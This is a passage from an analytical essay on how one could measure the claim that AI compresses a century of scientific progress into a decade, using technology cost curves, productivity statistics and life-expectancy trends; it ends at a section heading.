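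Some technologies have no trend of improvement to compare with. Over 150 years the price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three without a lasting fall, and nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive. Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and found statistically significant improvement in 53. We can't calculate a compression factor for the other 13, since any improvement would count as an enormous number of years of progress at the past rate.

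### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers usually describe performance curves in one of two ways. The general form of Moore's law holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = C e^(−*rt*),

where *t* is time in years, *r* is the rate of improvement and C is a constant. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aeroplane manufacturing, links cost to *x*, the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

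cost = C *x*^(−*w*).

Each doubling of cumulative production then cuts the cost by the same percentage. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these laws and four others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each technology, they fitted each formula to the data up to some past year and checked its forecasts against later data. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The forecasts differed about ten times more between technologies than between formulas. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

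Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two laws might be so hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, they describe the same curve, with *w* = *r*/*g*. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. For example, cumulative solar production doubled about every three years, so *g* ≈ 0.23. With *r* ≈ 0.10, *w* is about 0.43, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 26%.

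The two laws would predict different costs if AI changed how fast production grows. Suppose AI companies buy so many solar panels that cumulative production starts doubling every year and a half instead of every three years. Under Wright's law, costs would fall twice as fast as before. Someone using Moore's law as the baseline would report a compression factor of 2, but with Wright's law the factor would be 1, because the extra production fully explains the faster fall in costs. We can't tell from past data which baseline is right, since Nagy and colleagues had too few technologies whose production didn't grow at a steady exponential rate.

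### Years ahead of trend

Technologies improve at such different rates that the size of a gain means little by itself. Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee sorted US patents into 1,757 technology domains and estimated each domain's rate of improvement based on how central its patents are in the citation network. According to MIT News, the estimates run from 2% a year, for devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 216% a year. A technology improving at 216% a year gets about 100,000 times better in an ordinary decade, a gain that would take about 580 years at 2%.

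We can put these gains on one scale by converting them into years of progress at the technology's own past rate:

years of progress = ln(total gain) ÷ ln(1 + yearly rate).

A technology that improves 10% a year should improve 2.6-fold in ten years (1.1¹⁰). If it improves 6.7-fold instead, it has made 20 years of progress (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7), which puts it ten years ahead of trend and gives a compression factor of 2. A century of progress in the decade would be an improvement of about 13,800-fold, which requires 159% a year.

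AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) used the same idea to look for sudden jumps in past technology. In its example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year gains 200 units in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate, which puts the measure 95 years ahead of trend and would give a compression factor of 20.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and 15 of them had at least one jump worth a century or more of progress at the previous rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of trend. In 1987 a new material raised the highest known superconducting temperature by 140 years' worth of progress. Some of the jumps may come from patchy early records, and AI Impacts judged only ten events to be clear jumps of a century or more. Still, a few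 trends can jump by a century without AI, so anyone testing the compression claim has to choose the trends before the decade starts. They would also need a way to combine the results.

The result also depends on the shape we assume for the past trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if we assume that ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a curve that allows for accelerating growth. Similarly, if the cost of sequencing a genome fell from $500 to $10 in a decade, that would be about 30 years of progress at the rate since 2015 (a compression factor of 3), but only about five years at the 2001-2015 rate (a factor of 0.5).

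### Is it more than forecast error?

A technology can also run ahead of its trend by luck. Farmer and Lafond worked out how often to expect this, using a model called a random walk with drift:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + μ + noise.

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. In this model, a surprise in one year shifts every later year. If a factory fire raises prices, the trend continues from the higher price and does not return to the old line.

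To make a forecast, they average the yearly changes over the past *n* years and continue at that rate from the latest cost. The forecast goes wrong because new shocks accumulate, and because the estimated drift is slightly off, which matters more the further ahead we look. The typical error after τ years is roughly

K √(τ + τ²/*n*),

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. With K = 0.1 and 20 years of past data, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is 0.10 after one year, 0.39 after ten and 0.63 after twenty.

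Farmer and Lafond tested this on more than 6,000 forecasts of past costs. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Once they corrected for this, the model matched the errors well. The correction raises the typical ten-year error in the example from 0.39 to about 0.52.

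We can now check whether luck could explain the technology that gained 6.7-fold when we expected 2.6-fold. Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies are also noisier, and their data suggest a K of about 0.1 for one that improves 10% a year. The gap between 6.7 and 2.6 is 0.95 in natural logarithms, or 1.8 typical errors. If the pace of progress hadn't changed, a gain at least that large would happen about 4% of the time, and the 95% range for the decade would run from 0.9-fold to 7.7-fold. A compression factor of 2 in this one technology is therefore suggestive but could be luck.

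A factor of 10 would be about 16 typical errors above trend, which nobody could mistake for luck. How easily we could detect either factor depends on the technology. The drift and noise below come from Farmer and Lafond's cost records, which end around 2013, and the last two columns assume 20 years of past data for each:

| Cost of | Yearly fall | Noise (K) | Typical errors above trend after a decade, factor of 2 | Typical errors above trend after a decade, factor of 10 |
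|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 4 | 36 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 2 | 18 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 1.3 | 12 |
| US corn | 2% | 0.17 | 0.2 | 2 |

Corn prices vary so much with harvests and markets that even a century of progress in a decade would only just be detectable in them. Yields would be a better measure because they don't depend on the market.

Solar power provides a test. In late 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for about 10 cents a watt, or roughly 7.5 cents in 2013 dollars. If the 2013 trend had continued, the price would have been about 27 cents. The price therefore fell as much in 11 years as the trend predicted for about 24, a compression factor of 2.2. By Farmer and Lafond's method, the gap is about 1.7 typical forecast errors, and we should expect a price at least this far below the trend about one time in twenty. The comparison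 also exaggerates the progress, since Chinese factories had built far too much capacity and many were selling at a loss.

Forecasts may also be consistently too fast or too slow. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years. Energy technologies seem to improve faster than forecast. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which expert judgement and models based on Moore's and Wright's laws all tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. If that continues, ordinary progress in energy will look like mild compression.

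Better models can narrow the range of error, which makes a modest speed-up easier to detect. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compared ways of forecasting renewable energy costs in individual countries. A model that tied each country to the global average was about as accurate as one that followed each country separately, but it had a smaller range of error.

### Where the curves run out

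If a century of progress means a century of constant growth, transistor counts would double fifty times, which is a factor of about 10¹⁵. A chip that now has 100 billion transistors would then have 10²⁶. A large piece of silicon contains only about 3 × 10²² atoms, so the chip would need more than 3,000 transistors per atom. Engineers could not achieve this even in a thousand years. They have also needed ever more researchers just to keep the current trend going.

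Wright's law runs into a similar limit. If solar production doubled every three years for a century, it would double 33 times and grow about ten-billion-fold. The panels would cover the Earth many times over.

We could avoid some of these limits by measuring what a technology does rather than how people build it. Computing power per dollar improved even before the microchip, and might keep improving after engineers stop shrinking transistors. But a measure that covers several generations of technology can follow a different trend from any one generation. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, which would make a century of progress more than fifty doublings.

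Measuring how well a technology serves its purpose also helps with new technologies, which have no past curve. Nobody could have extrapolated the performance of telegraph cables in 1857, but people already knew how long a message took to cross the Atlantic by ship. However, a new technology usually serves several purposes. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar. Penicillin did not put the fall in US syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of trend.

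Cost curves also leave out improvements in quality. Farmer and Lafond's data include television sets, which became much better as well as cheaper, so the fall in price understates progress. Electricity can cost more when governments require cleaner or safer power stations, but the curve doesn't measure those benefits.

Pure science has few performance curves. AI Impacts tracked the energy of particle accelerators and the highest temperature at which a material superconducts. Accelerator energy never jumped ahead by more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Both curves measure physicists' machines and materials rather than their theories. Mathematicians have nothing comparable for theorems, so performance curves, like patents, can't measure progress in abstract fields.

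Biology is an intermediate case, because people can measure how well its tools work, but better tools do not bring a proportional increase in discoveries. The cost of reading a genome fell almost 200,000-fold between 2001 and 2022, but Amodei still put the rate of major discoveries in biology at about one a year.

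## Could we use productivity growth?

Economists can measure progress in solar panels, drugs and computer chips on one scale by calculating how much more an economy produces from the same labour and capital. Their usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), which MacAskill and Moorhouse use in their model of the compression claim.

### How economists calculate it

The calculation starts from the assumption that output, Y, depends on capital, K, labour, L, and a multiplier, A, that stands for everything else:

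Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α).

A is TFP. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists rewrite the equation in growth rates and solve for it:

growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L.

The weight α is capital's share of total costs. If firms divide their spending so that an extra dollar on either input would bring in the same return, a 1% increase in an input that makes up 40% of costs should raise output by about 0.4%.

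For 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives output growth of 2.6% in US private business outside farming. Capital grew 2.7% and labour 1.1%. Hours worked rose only 0.4%, and most of the rest of the labour figure reflects a more skilled and experienced workforce. Combined inputs grew 1.7%, which implies weights of about 0.375 for capital and 0.625 for labour. So

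TFP growth = 2.6 − (0.375 × 2.7 + 0.625 × 1.1) = 2.6 − 1.7 = 0.9%.

The bureau reports 0.8% because it works from unrounded numbers. Since TFP is whatever growth remains, it also includes the effects of economies of scale, workers moving to more productive firms, and errors in any of the other figures.

### The American record

Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat have estimated US TFP back to 1890. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) uses their data to estimate that trend growth was about 1.5% a year until the 1930s, rose to around 2% in the following decades, and has declined since the 1970s. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) covers recent decades with a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, whose *Total Factor Productivity* page has the latest quarters.

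| Period | TFP growth per year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 to the 1930s | about 1.5% | Jones and colleagues |
| 1940s to 1960s | about 2% | Jones and colleagues |
| 1996-2004 | 2% | Li |
| 2005-2022 | 0.5% | Li |
| 2007-2019 | 0.6% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2019-2025 | 1.0% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 0.7% | Li |
| Year to mid-2026 | −0.4% | San Francisco Fed |

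Total factor productivity (TFP) growing at 1% a year rises 2.7-fold in a century. Matching that rise in a decade would require growth of about 10.5% a year, and the United States has never come close to that rate. In its best periods, US TFP has grown 2% a year. A decade at that pace would raise TFP by 22%, which is about 20 years of progress at 1%, or a compression factor of 2.

No single year has come close either. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) capped the fastest years of 1947-2019 at the 95th percentile, 3.7%. Even ten straight years at 3.7% would bring only about 37 years of progress at 1%.

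TFP growth varies from year to year by about 1.2 percentage points in Philippon's data, and one year's growth doesn't predict the next. A ten-year average should therefore usually be within about 0.4 points of the true trend. A tenfold increase in TFP growth would be too large to be noise. A doubling would be much harder to attribute to AI, because TFP grew four times as fast in 1996-2004 as in 2005-2022 for reasons unrelated to AI.

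### Does TFP grow by a constant amount?

Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, argues that TFP rises by the same *amount* each year, not by the same percentage. If we set US TFP at 1 in 1947, it has gained about 0.025 a year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, but it is about 0.8% now that the level is near 3. On this view, the growth rate has fallen because the base has grown, and there has been no slowdown to explain.

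He tested the idea by fitting an additive and an exponential model to data from 1947-1983 and comparing their predictions for 1984-2019. TFP followed the additive line and fell well short of the exponential curve. Jones and colleagues then repeated the comparison on data from 1890 to 2022, starting from a 90% prior probability that growth was exponential. By the end of the period, nearly all the probability had shifted to the additive model. Its typical ten-year forecast error was 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the exponential model (on an index that starts at 1 in 1890). The additive model also forecast better in 22 of 23 countries.

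The additive baseline lowers the target. TFP should now be at about 2.98 on the 1947 index, and another hundred years of growth at 0.025 a year would take it to 5.48. Achieving that 1.84-fold rise in ten years would take growth of 6.3% a year, rather than the 10.5% needed to match a century of constant 1% growth. At a constant 1%, the same rise would take about 61 years.

For TFP, then, the easier constant-amount reading also has evidence behind it.

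The additive model still allows for accelerations, but in rare steps. Philippon finds one in the US record, around 1930, when the yearly gain rose roughly three-and-a-half-fold. British figures for output per person suggest two earlier steps, around 1650 and 1830. The compression claim would require a tenfold step. Neither model could have predicted the 1930 step from earlier data, so we can't use either to estimate how likely another one is.

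A critique cited by a commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, an online forum thread, casts doubt on the additive model. It finds that exponentials fit longer periods better, and that the straight line's recent advantage comes mostly from how the models treat errors. Jones and colleagues have since tried several treatments of the errors with the same result, but they concede that they can't reject a model that curves upwards more gently than a full exponential. When Philippon simulated exponential growth, his postwar test wrongly favoured the additive model by as much as it had in the real data about 2% of the time, or 4% in simulations that happened to include a slowdown.

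New data will not soon show which forecast is right. Philippon calculates that at 2% growth and with modest noise, the two forecasts take about ten years to separate clearly. At today's 0.8%, the same formula gives about 24 years. Anyone testing the compression claim would have to choose a baseline without knowing which is right, or report the compression factor for both.

### The case for TFP

TFP weights each advance by what people pay for it, so a drug with millions of buyers counts for more than a patent nobody uses, and no historian or panel has to rank them.

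TFP is also hard to inflate. If an AI company published a million worthless papers, the paper count would rise by a million, but TFP would fall slightly, because the company would have used labour and computing power without producing anything that others wanted. In the American figures, research spending adds to a company's capital, so research that leads to no extra sales raises the company's inputs without raising its output, which lowers its TFP.

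Finally, TFP covers almost the whole economy in one number, so nobody can pick only the technologies that did well. I think this is the best reason to include it in any test of MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim, which is about progress averaged over everything. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure leaves out government, households and nonprofit institutions, which excludes most American universities and many hospitals.

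### Capacity use and revisions

When customers order more, a factory can run its machines longer and its staff can work harder. Output then rises faster than measured inputs, so TFP goes up even if technology hasn't improved. The San Francisco Fed estimates this effect and subtracts it. In the four quarters to mid-2026, TFP grew 1.1%, but heavier use of workers and machines accounted for 1.5 percentage points, leaving the −0.4% in the table.

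TFP can fall without any loss of technical knowledge. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that it fell in 70 of 86 manufacturing industries in 2023. Output shrank in 64 of them, while many firms were buying more materials and equipment.

Swings like these mostly cancel out over a decade, so they matter more to people who want an early reading. Revisions also matter more to them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that TFP in private business grew 1.3% in 2024. New source data raised the estimate to 1.5% (*Revised total factor productivity 2024*, 2025), and by March 2026 it was 1.6%.

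### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that TFP mismeasures the effects of new technologies in a predictable way. To benefit from a technology such as AI, companies have to retrain staff, reorganise work and build software. Much of this is investment, but the accounts do not count it as output.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It assigns five of them to rebuild its processes around AI, and output drops to 95. Measured TFP falls 5%, although the five workers have built something valuable. A few years later all 100 are back at their old jobs, and the new processes let them make 104 units. Measured TFP is now 4% higher than at the start, but the gain is a return on the new processes, which were never counted as capital. Plotted over time, measured TFP follows a J-shaped curve.

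Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the effect in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used the stock-market value of listed companies to infer what their research, software and organisation were worth. According to the *Editors' Overview* (2026) in the *International Productivity Monitor*, they found that standard figures may understate US TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year, largely because of software, and that the effect was much smaller in Europe and Japan.

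An error of 1.6 points is twice the growth that the bureau reported for 2025. If the upper estimate applied to that year, actual growth would have been about 2.4%, close to the postwar best. So the J-curve could hide a compression factor of 2 or 3, but not a factor of 10, which would require another eight points of growth.

### Free goods, health and basic science

TFP also misses benefits that people do not pay for. If a family stops paying $2,000 a year for a tutor and uses a free AI system that teaches just as well, measured spending on education falls by $2,000. If the tutor then finds other work of equal value, total measured output is unchanged, even though the economy now has both the lessons and the tutor's new work.

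The same thing can happen with a cure. Suppose a $100 pill replaces a $50,000 operation. If statisticians treat the pill as a new product rather than a much cheaper version of the operation, they record little or no improvement. They also count the extra years that patients live only through what those patients earn and produce. This is a serious problem for testing Amodei's claim, since longer and healthier lives are most of what he predicts.

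Basic science usually has no price. The Federation of American Scientists' *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development*, a 2026 research agenda, notes that studies of the returns to research rarely capture the value of knowledge itself. The Navier–Stokes proof will add nothing to TFP unless somebody uses it to improve a product or process.

### How TFP can give the wrong answer

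TFP can grow slowly during a burst of discovery. CRISPR gene editing, mRNA vaccines and AlphaFold all arrived between 2005 and 2022, when US TFP grew only 0.5% a year. TFP alone would suggest that science moved at a quarter of its 1996-2004 speed. These discoveries may raise TFP once companies have built enough on them, but the delay between research and productivity could easily be longer than the decade we want to measure.

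TFP can also jump when people put old ideas to wider use. Philippon links the step around 1930 to the large-scale use of electricity, which factories and homes had been using since the nineteenth century. The economic historian Alexander Field has called 1929-1941 the most technologically progressive years in American economic history. Physicists had worked out relativity and much of quantum mechanics before 1930, while TFP was still rising slowly. In a more extreme case, China's TFP went from stagnation to rapid growth around 1980, as the government freed up markets and firms adopted methods that richer countries already had.

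AI might have a similar effect. If it taught every company to work as well as the best in its industry, TFP could rise enormously over ten years. People would be much richer, and the compression claim might come true as measured by TFP, but scientists would have discovered no more than usual.

AI could also push the figures the other way. If companies run millions of AI workers in data centres, statisticians will count the data centres as capital. They would then attribute much of the extra output to extra capital rather than higher TFP.

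### What economists see so far

This may already be happening on a small scale. US labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% in 2005-2022. Li attributes 1.3 of those 2.5 percentage points to investment in capital and heavier use of it. She also finds that industries that adopted AI faster, such as information, finance and education, have not generally added more to productivity growth than they did before the pandemic, though professional services has.

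A paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a think tank, compares slightly different years and finds that sectors using more AI did tend to speed up more. There are so few sectors that leaving out retail alone makes the relationship more than twice as strong, though the paper warns that dropping an inconvenient sector is "treading on thin statistical ice".

Others are more confident. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a claim that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was moving into the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. Official figures published a month later showed labour productivity growth slowing from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, and TFP growth from 1.5% to 0.8%. An abstract for a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, argues that AI is already visible in the data because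 software and software research contributed half of US labour productivity growth in 2017-2024, but much of that software had little to do with AI.

Output per worker has also often grown about as fast as it did in 2025, when the economy grew 2.2% and employment grew about 0.1%. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, reports that the gap between economic growth and employment growth has been at least two points in nearly a third of the years since 1950. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* finds that clear signs of AI are hard to detect in economy-wide statistics, and that productivity may stagnate or even fall before it rises.

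The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the probability that a productivity boom has begun. Its model assumes that the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth. At the end of 2025, the probability of being in a high-growth period was 57% based on labour productivity but only 21% based on TFP.

The economists then ran the same model on the 1990s, using only data up to 1997. The probabilities were rising, with labour productivity again ahead of TFP, but were still too low to confirm a boom. We now know that one was under way and lasted until about 2004. Economists at the time had even less evidence, because the model used revised figures that were not yet available to them.

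## Could we use gains in health and welfare?

On the welfare view of progress, we pay for science mostly because it makes lives longer, healthier and more comfortable, so we should measure it by how much better off people are. TFP barely reflects longer lives, so by this standard it has a serious fault. The welfare view suits Amodei's claim, since he singles out biology for its "potential to directly and unambiguously improve the quality of human life" (quoted in McCarty, *Levers for Biological Progress*).

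### Putting a price on longer life

To value gains in health, economists start with how much money people will accept in return for a small risk of death. Suppose workers demand an extra $500 a year to do a job with a one in 10,000 higher yearly chance of a fatal accident. Ten thousand of these workers would together receive an extra $5 million a year, and on average one more of them would die each year. Economists would then put the value of a statistical life at $5 million, although none of the workers would accept certain death for that sum. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) uses $6.3 million, the figure that the US Environmental Protection Agency had adopted.

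They also need a value for each *year* of life, because saving a 20-year-old adds more years than saving a 90-year-old. They use wages and spending to estimate how that value changes with age, then scale the results so that the average value of a life between 25 and 55 is $6.3 million. A year is worth more than $350,000 at around age 50, and less than half that at 80. For a person aged *a*, the gain from lower death rates is

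gain = Σ *v*(*t*) × [S_new(*t*) − S_old(*t*)] ÷ (1 + *r*)^(*t* − *a*),

where *v*(*t*) is the value of a year at age *t*, S(*t*) is the chance of surviving to that age, and *r* is the interest rate. If a 50-year-old's chance of being alive at 70 rises from 80% to 85%, and a year at 70 is worth $200,000, that one year adds 0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000 before discounting.

By this method, the rise in American life expectancy over the twentieth century, about 30 years, was worth more than $1.2 million to the average person alive in 2000. As a check, Murphy and Topel imagine offering a 30-year-old man $1 million to live with the death rates of 1900, which would shorten his life expectancy by 11.3 years. On their estimates, the choice would be close. The gains between 1970 and 2000 were worth about $95 trillion to the country, or $61 trillion after subtracting the growth in medical spending. In a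 2003 study that Murphy and Topel cite, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that Americans' gains in health since 1950 were worth about as much as their gains in ordinary living standards.

These sums leave out the quality of the extra years. Health economists often adjust for quality using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year from 0 to 1 by health, so that two years at half of full health count as one. The adjustment matters because *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States* reports that world life expectancy rose 6.5 years over two decades while healthy life expectancy rose only 5.4. Murphy and Topel made a rough estimate and concluded that better health might be worth more than longer life, but they assumed that a 55-year-old with the same death rate as a 49-year-old in 1970 also feels as healthy.

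### Trouble with dollars

Murphy and Topel also valued each decade's new life-years at the incomes of the time. The average American gained life-years worth about $2,400 a year in the 1960s and $12,800 a year in the 1970s. By this measure, progress in health sped up more than fivefold without AI, so a baseline taken from a single decade could be badly misleading.

The value of a life-year also depends on income. Murphy and Topel estimate that it rises by at least 1.33% for every 1% rise in income. If AI doubled everyone's income, the same drug would count as at least 2.5 times as much progress (2^1.33) as before. For the same reason, a malaria vaccine for poor children could count for less than a slightly better heart drug for rich adults. QALYs avoid both problems by giving a healthy year the same weight regardless of who lives it.

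### The social return to research

With benefits in dollars, we can compare them with the cost of research. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves a year of research spending, about 2.7% of GDP. But it reaches every later level of income a year late, which leaves it 1.8% poorer each year from then on. At a discount rate of 5%, the return is

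(*g* ÷ *r*) ÷ (*x* ÷ *y*) = (0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 ≈ 13.3,

where *g* is growth in income per person, *r* is the discount rate and *x* ÷ *y* is research spending as a share of GDP. Each dollar of research therefore brings about $13 of benefits.

This calculation attributes all growth to formal research and assumes that research pays off immediately. With a 20-year delay, the return falls to $4.90. With no delay, but counting the investment in equipment that puts new ideas to use, the return is about $4-5. Jones and Summers treat $5 as a conservative estimate.

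Counting the value of longer lives pushes the figure up. To include it, they multiply the return by

1 + [*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (*g*ₕ ÷ *g*),

where *s* is health's share of a broader measure of consumption and *g*ₕ is the growth rate of that share's value. With *s* at 25% and Nordhaus's estimate of 2% for *g*ₕ, the multiplier is about 1.37, and the $13 becomes $18.

The compression claim is this thought experiment in reverse, since society would reach each level of income and health early instead of late. But the return doesn't measure how fast progress is. If AI halved the cost of research and discoveries kept coming at the old pace, the return would double but the compression factor would stay at 1.

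### A century of life expectancy

Life expectancy is a simpler unit that doesn't need prices. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) tracks female life expectancy in whichever country had the highest each year from 1840. The record rose from about 45 years, in Sweden, to almost 85, in Japan. The rise was so close to a straight line that the paper suggests it might be "the most remarkable regularity of mass endeavor ever observed". The slope was 0.243 years per calendar year, so a century of progress is about 24 years of life expectancy.

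Because the line is straight, the constant-amount reading is the natural one. Little depends on this, since a century at the present percentage rate would add about 28 years instead. The choice of population matters much more:

| Series | Years gained per decade | A century's worth |
|---|---|---|
| Women, record country, 1840-2000 | 2.4 | 24 |
| Men, record country, same period | 2.2 | 22 |
| United States, twentieth century | 3.0 | 30 |
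| World, about two recent decades | 3.3 | 33 |
| World, healthy years only | 2.7 | 27 |
| Japanese women, 2000-2024 | 1.0 | 10 |

Average life expectancy worldwide has risen faster than the record because poor countries have been adopting methods that rich ones already had. The record is therefore a better measure of new science. Japanese women held it when Oeppen and Vaupel wrote, and their life expectancy has since risen only to about 87, while the earlier trend would have reached about 90. If a decade of AI-driven progress added ten years to life expectancy, the compression factor would be about 4 relative to the long-run trend in the record and 10 relative to Japan's recent rate.

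### Period and cohort

These figures are *period* life expectancies. Each is the average age at death of an imaginary group of people who live their whole lives under one year's death rates. *Cohort* life expectancy is the average age at death of the people actually born in a given year, so nobody knows it for sure until almost all of them have died. When health is improving, the period figure underestimates how long today's babies will live on average, because they will benefit from later advances.

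Suppose that in 2035 doctors begin using a drug that halves the death rate at every age. Adult death rates double roughly every eight years of age, so every adult would face the risks of someone eight years younger. Period life expectancy would jump by about eight years almost at once, equal to 33 years of progress on the record trend. People born in 1955 would gain only about three years on average, because they would have lived under the old rates until age 80, and many would have died by then. People born in 2035 would gain all eight, but nobody could confirm that until the next century.

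By the same arithmetic, a century of progress would add 24 years to life expectancy. That would take three halvings of death rates, so rates at every age would have to fall by about seven-eighths within the decade. Doubling an 85-year lifespan, as Amodei hopes, would be about 350 years of progress.

By contrast, if children took a treatment that stopped them developing heart disease in their seventies, period life expectancy would hardly change for half a century, because no 70-year-old would have taken it. Murphy and Topel give the similar example of newborn care that prevents heart attacks fifty years later. The children's cohort life expectancy would rise immediately, but we could only forecast it. A measurement at the end of the decade would therefore favour treatments for people who are already old or sick.

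### Have the gains slowed?

In 2024 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall since 1990. They argued that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless researchers find a way to slow ageing itself.

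The usual answer to warnings of this kind is that earlier ones failed. In 1928 Louis Dublin put the ceiling on life expectancy at 64.75 years, unaware that women in New Zealand had already passed it. Olshansky and two co-authors wrote in 1990 that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years without a breakthrough against ageing, and Japanese women exceeded that in 1996. Oeppen and Vaupel found that life expectancy had passed experts' ceilings an average of five years after publication. They also argued that gains can seem to level off when a lagging country finishes catching up or a leading one falls behind, which would affect any average over a fixed group of countries. A later review by Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher restated the case and described gains as continuing at the old pace.

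When life expectancy passes a predicted limit, the forecaster was wrong about the limit, but gains can still slow without reaching one. Vallin and Meslé argued in *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* that the straight line hides phases of faster and slower gains, and that the fight against heart disease brought slower gains than the earlier fight against infections. One reason is that saving a baby adds about 80 years to a life, while saving an 85-year-old adds only a few. Medical science could therefore advance as fast as ever while life expectancy rose more slowly.

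The Japanese figures are also evidence of the slowdown, although the pandemic accounts for some of the shortfall. A slower baseline makes the compression claim easier to meet. Olshansky's forecast doesn't contradict Amodei's, because Olshansky assumes that nobody slows ageing, while Amodei expects AI to help slow it.

### How much is due to science?

People also live longer because of higher incomes, better food, education and sanitation, and Oeppen and Vaupel stress that the contribution of each varies with age, place and disease. The physician Thomas McKeown argued that better living standards caused most of the increase in lifespan, because deaths from tuberculosis had fallen steeply before doctors had an effective drug. David Cutler, Angus Deaton and Adriana Lleras-Muney concluded in 2006, in a passage that Jones and Summers quote, that "knowledge, science and technology are the keys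 to any coherent explanation".

Clean water is an example of how hard it is to attribute health gains to science. Cutler and Grant Miller credited it with nearly half of the fall in deaths in large American cities in the early twentieth century, but Mark Anderson, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees later re-examined the evidence and found a much smaller effect. Even if we agreed on a figure, we would have to decide whether to credit the gain to science. Jones and Summers do, because water treatment rested on the germ theory of disease, just as campaigns against smoking rested on studies of its harm, but someone else might credit the cities that paid for the pipes.

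This choice can double the compression factor. Suppose science was responsible for half of the 24 years of life gained over a century. If new treatments then added 12 years in an AI decade, the factor would be 10 measured against science's share, but only 5 measured against the whole gain.

We would also have to separate the sources of gains in the AI decade. Some would come from drugs discovered before the decade began, and some from changes that involve no new medical science, such as fewer crashes because of self-driving cars. Demographers can already split a change in life expectancy by age and cause of death, as *Changes in life expectancy 1950–2010* does for selected countries. To split it by the date of the underlying discovery, they would have to trace each treatment back to its origins.

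### Knowledge without benefits, and harm

If cosmologists worked out what dark matter is, life expectancy would not change. Most pure mathematics doesn't improve health or welfare either until somebody puts it to use, which can take a long time. Jones and Summers point out that satellite navigation depends on general relativity, which physicists had for decades before engineers needed it. Someone who values science only for its benefits can accept such a delay, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also count progress in abstract fields, so they can't use gains in health and welfare as their only measure.

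New technology can also shorten lives, and if we measure progress by welfare, we should subtract that loss. Murphy and Topel do this when they break down life expectancy by cause of death. Between 1950 and 1980, rising cancer death rates, for which smoking was a major cause, took about 0.44 years off American men's life expectancy. Later progress against cancer left a net gain of only 0.01 years over the half-century. Likewise, if we count the lives saved by AI's drugs, we should subtract the deaths caused by its other uses.

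Harms that have not happened yet are harder to count. Suppose AI creates a 1% yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that would kill ten million people. (These numbers are invented.) The expected loss is 100,000 lives a year, or $630 billion at $6.3 million each. But there is a 90% chance that the pandemic doesn't happen within the decade, and life expectancy would then not reflect the risk. We would have to estimate the expected loss separately and subtract it from the gains.

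## What was the rate before AI?

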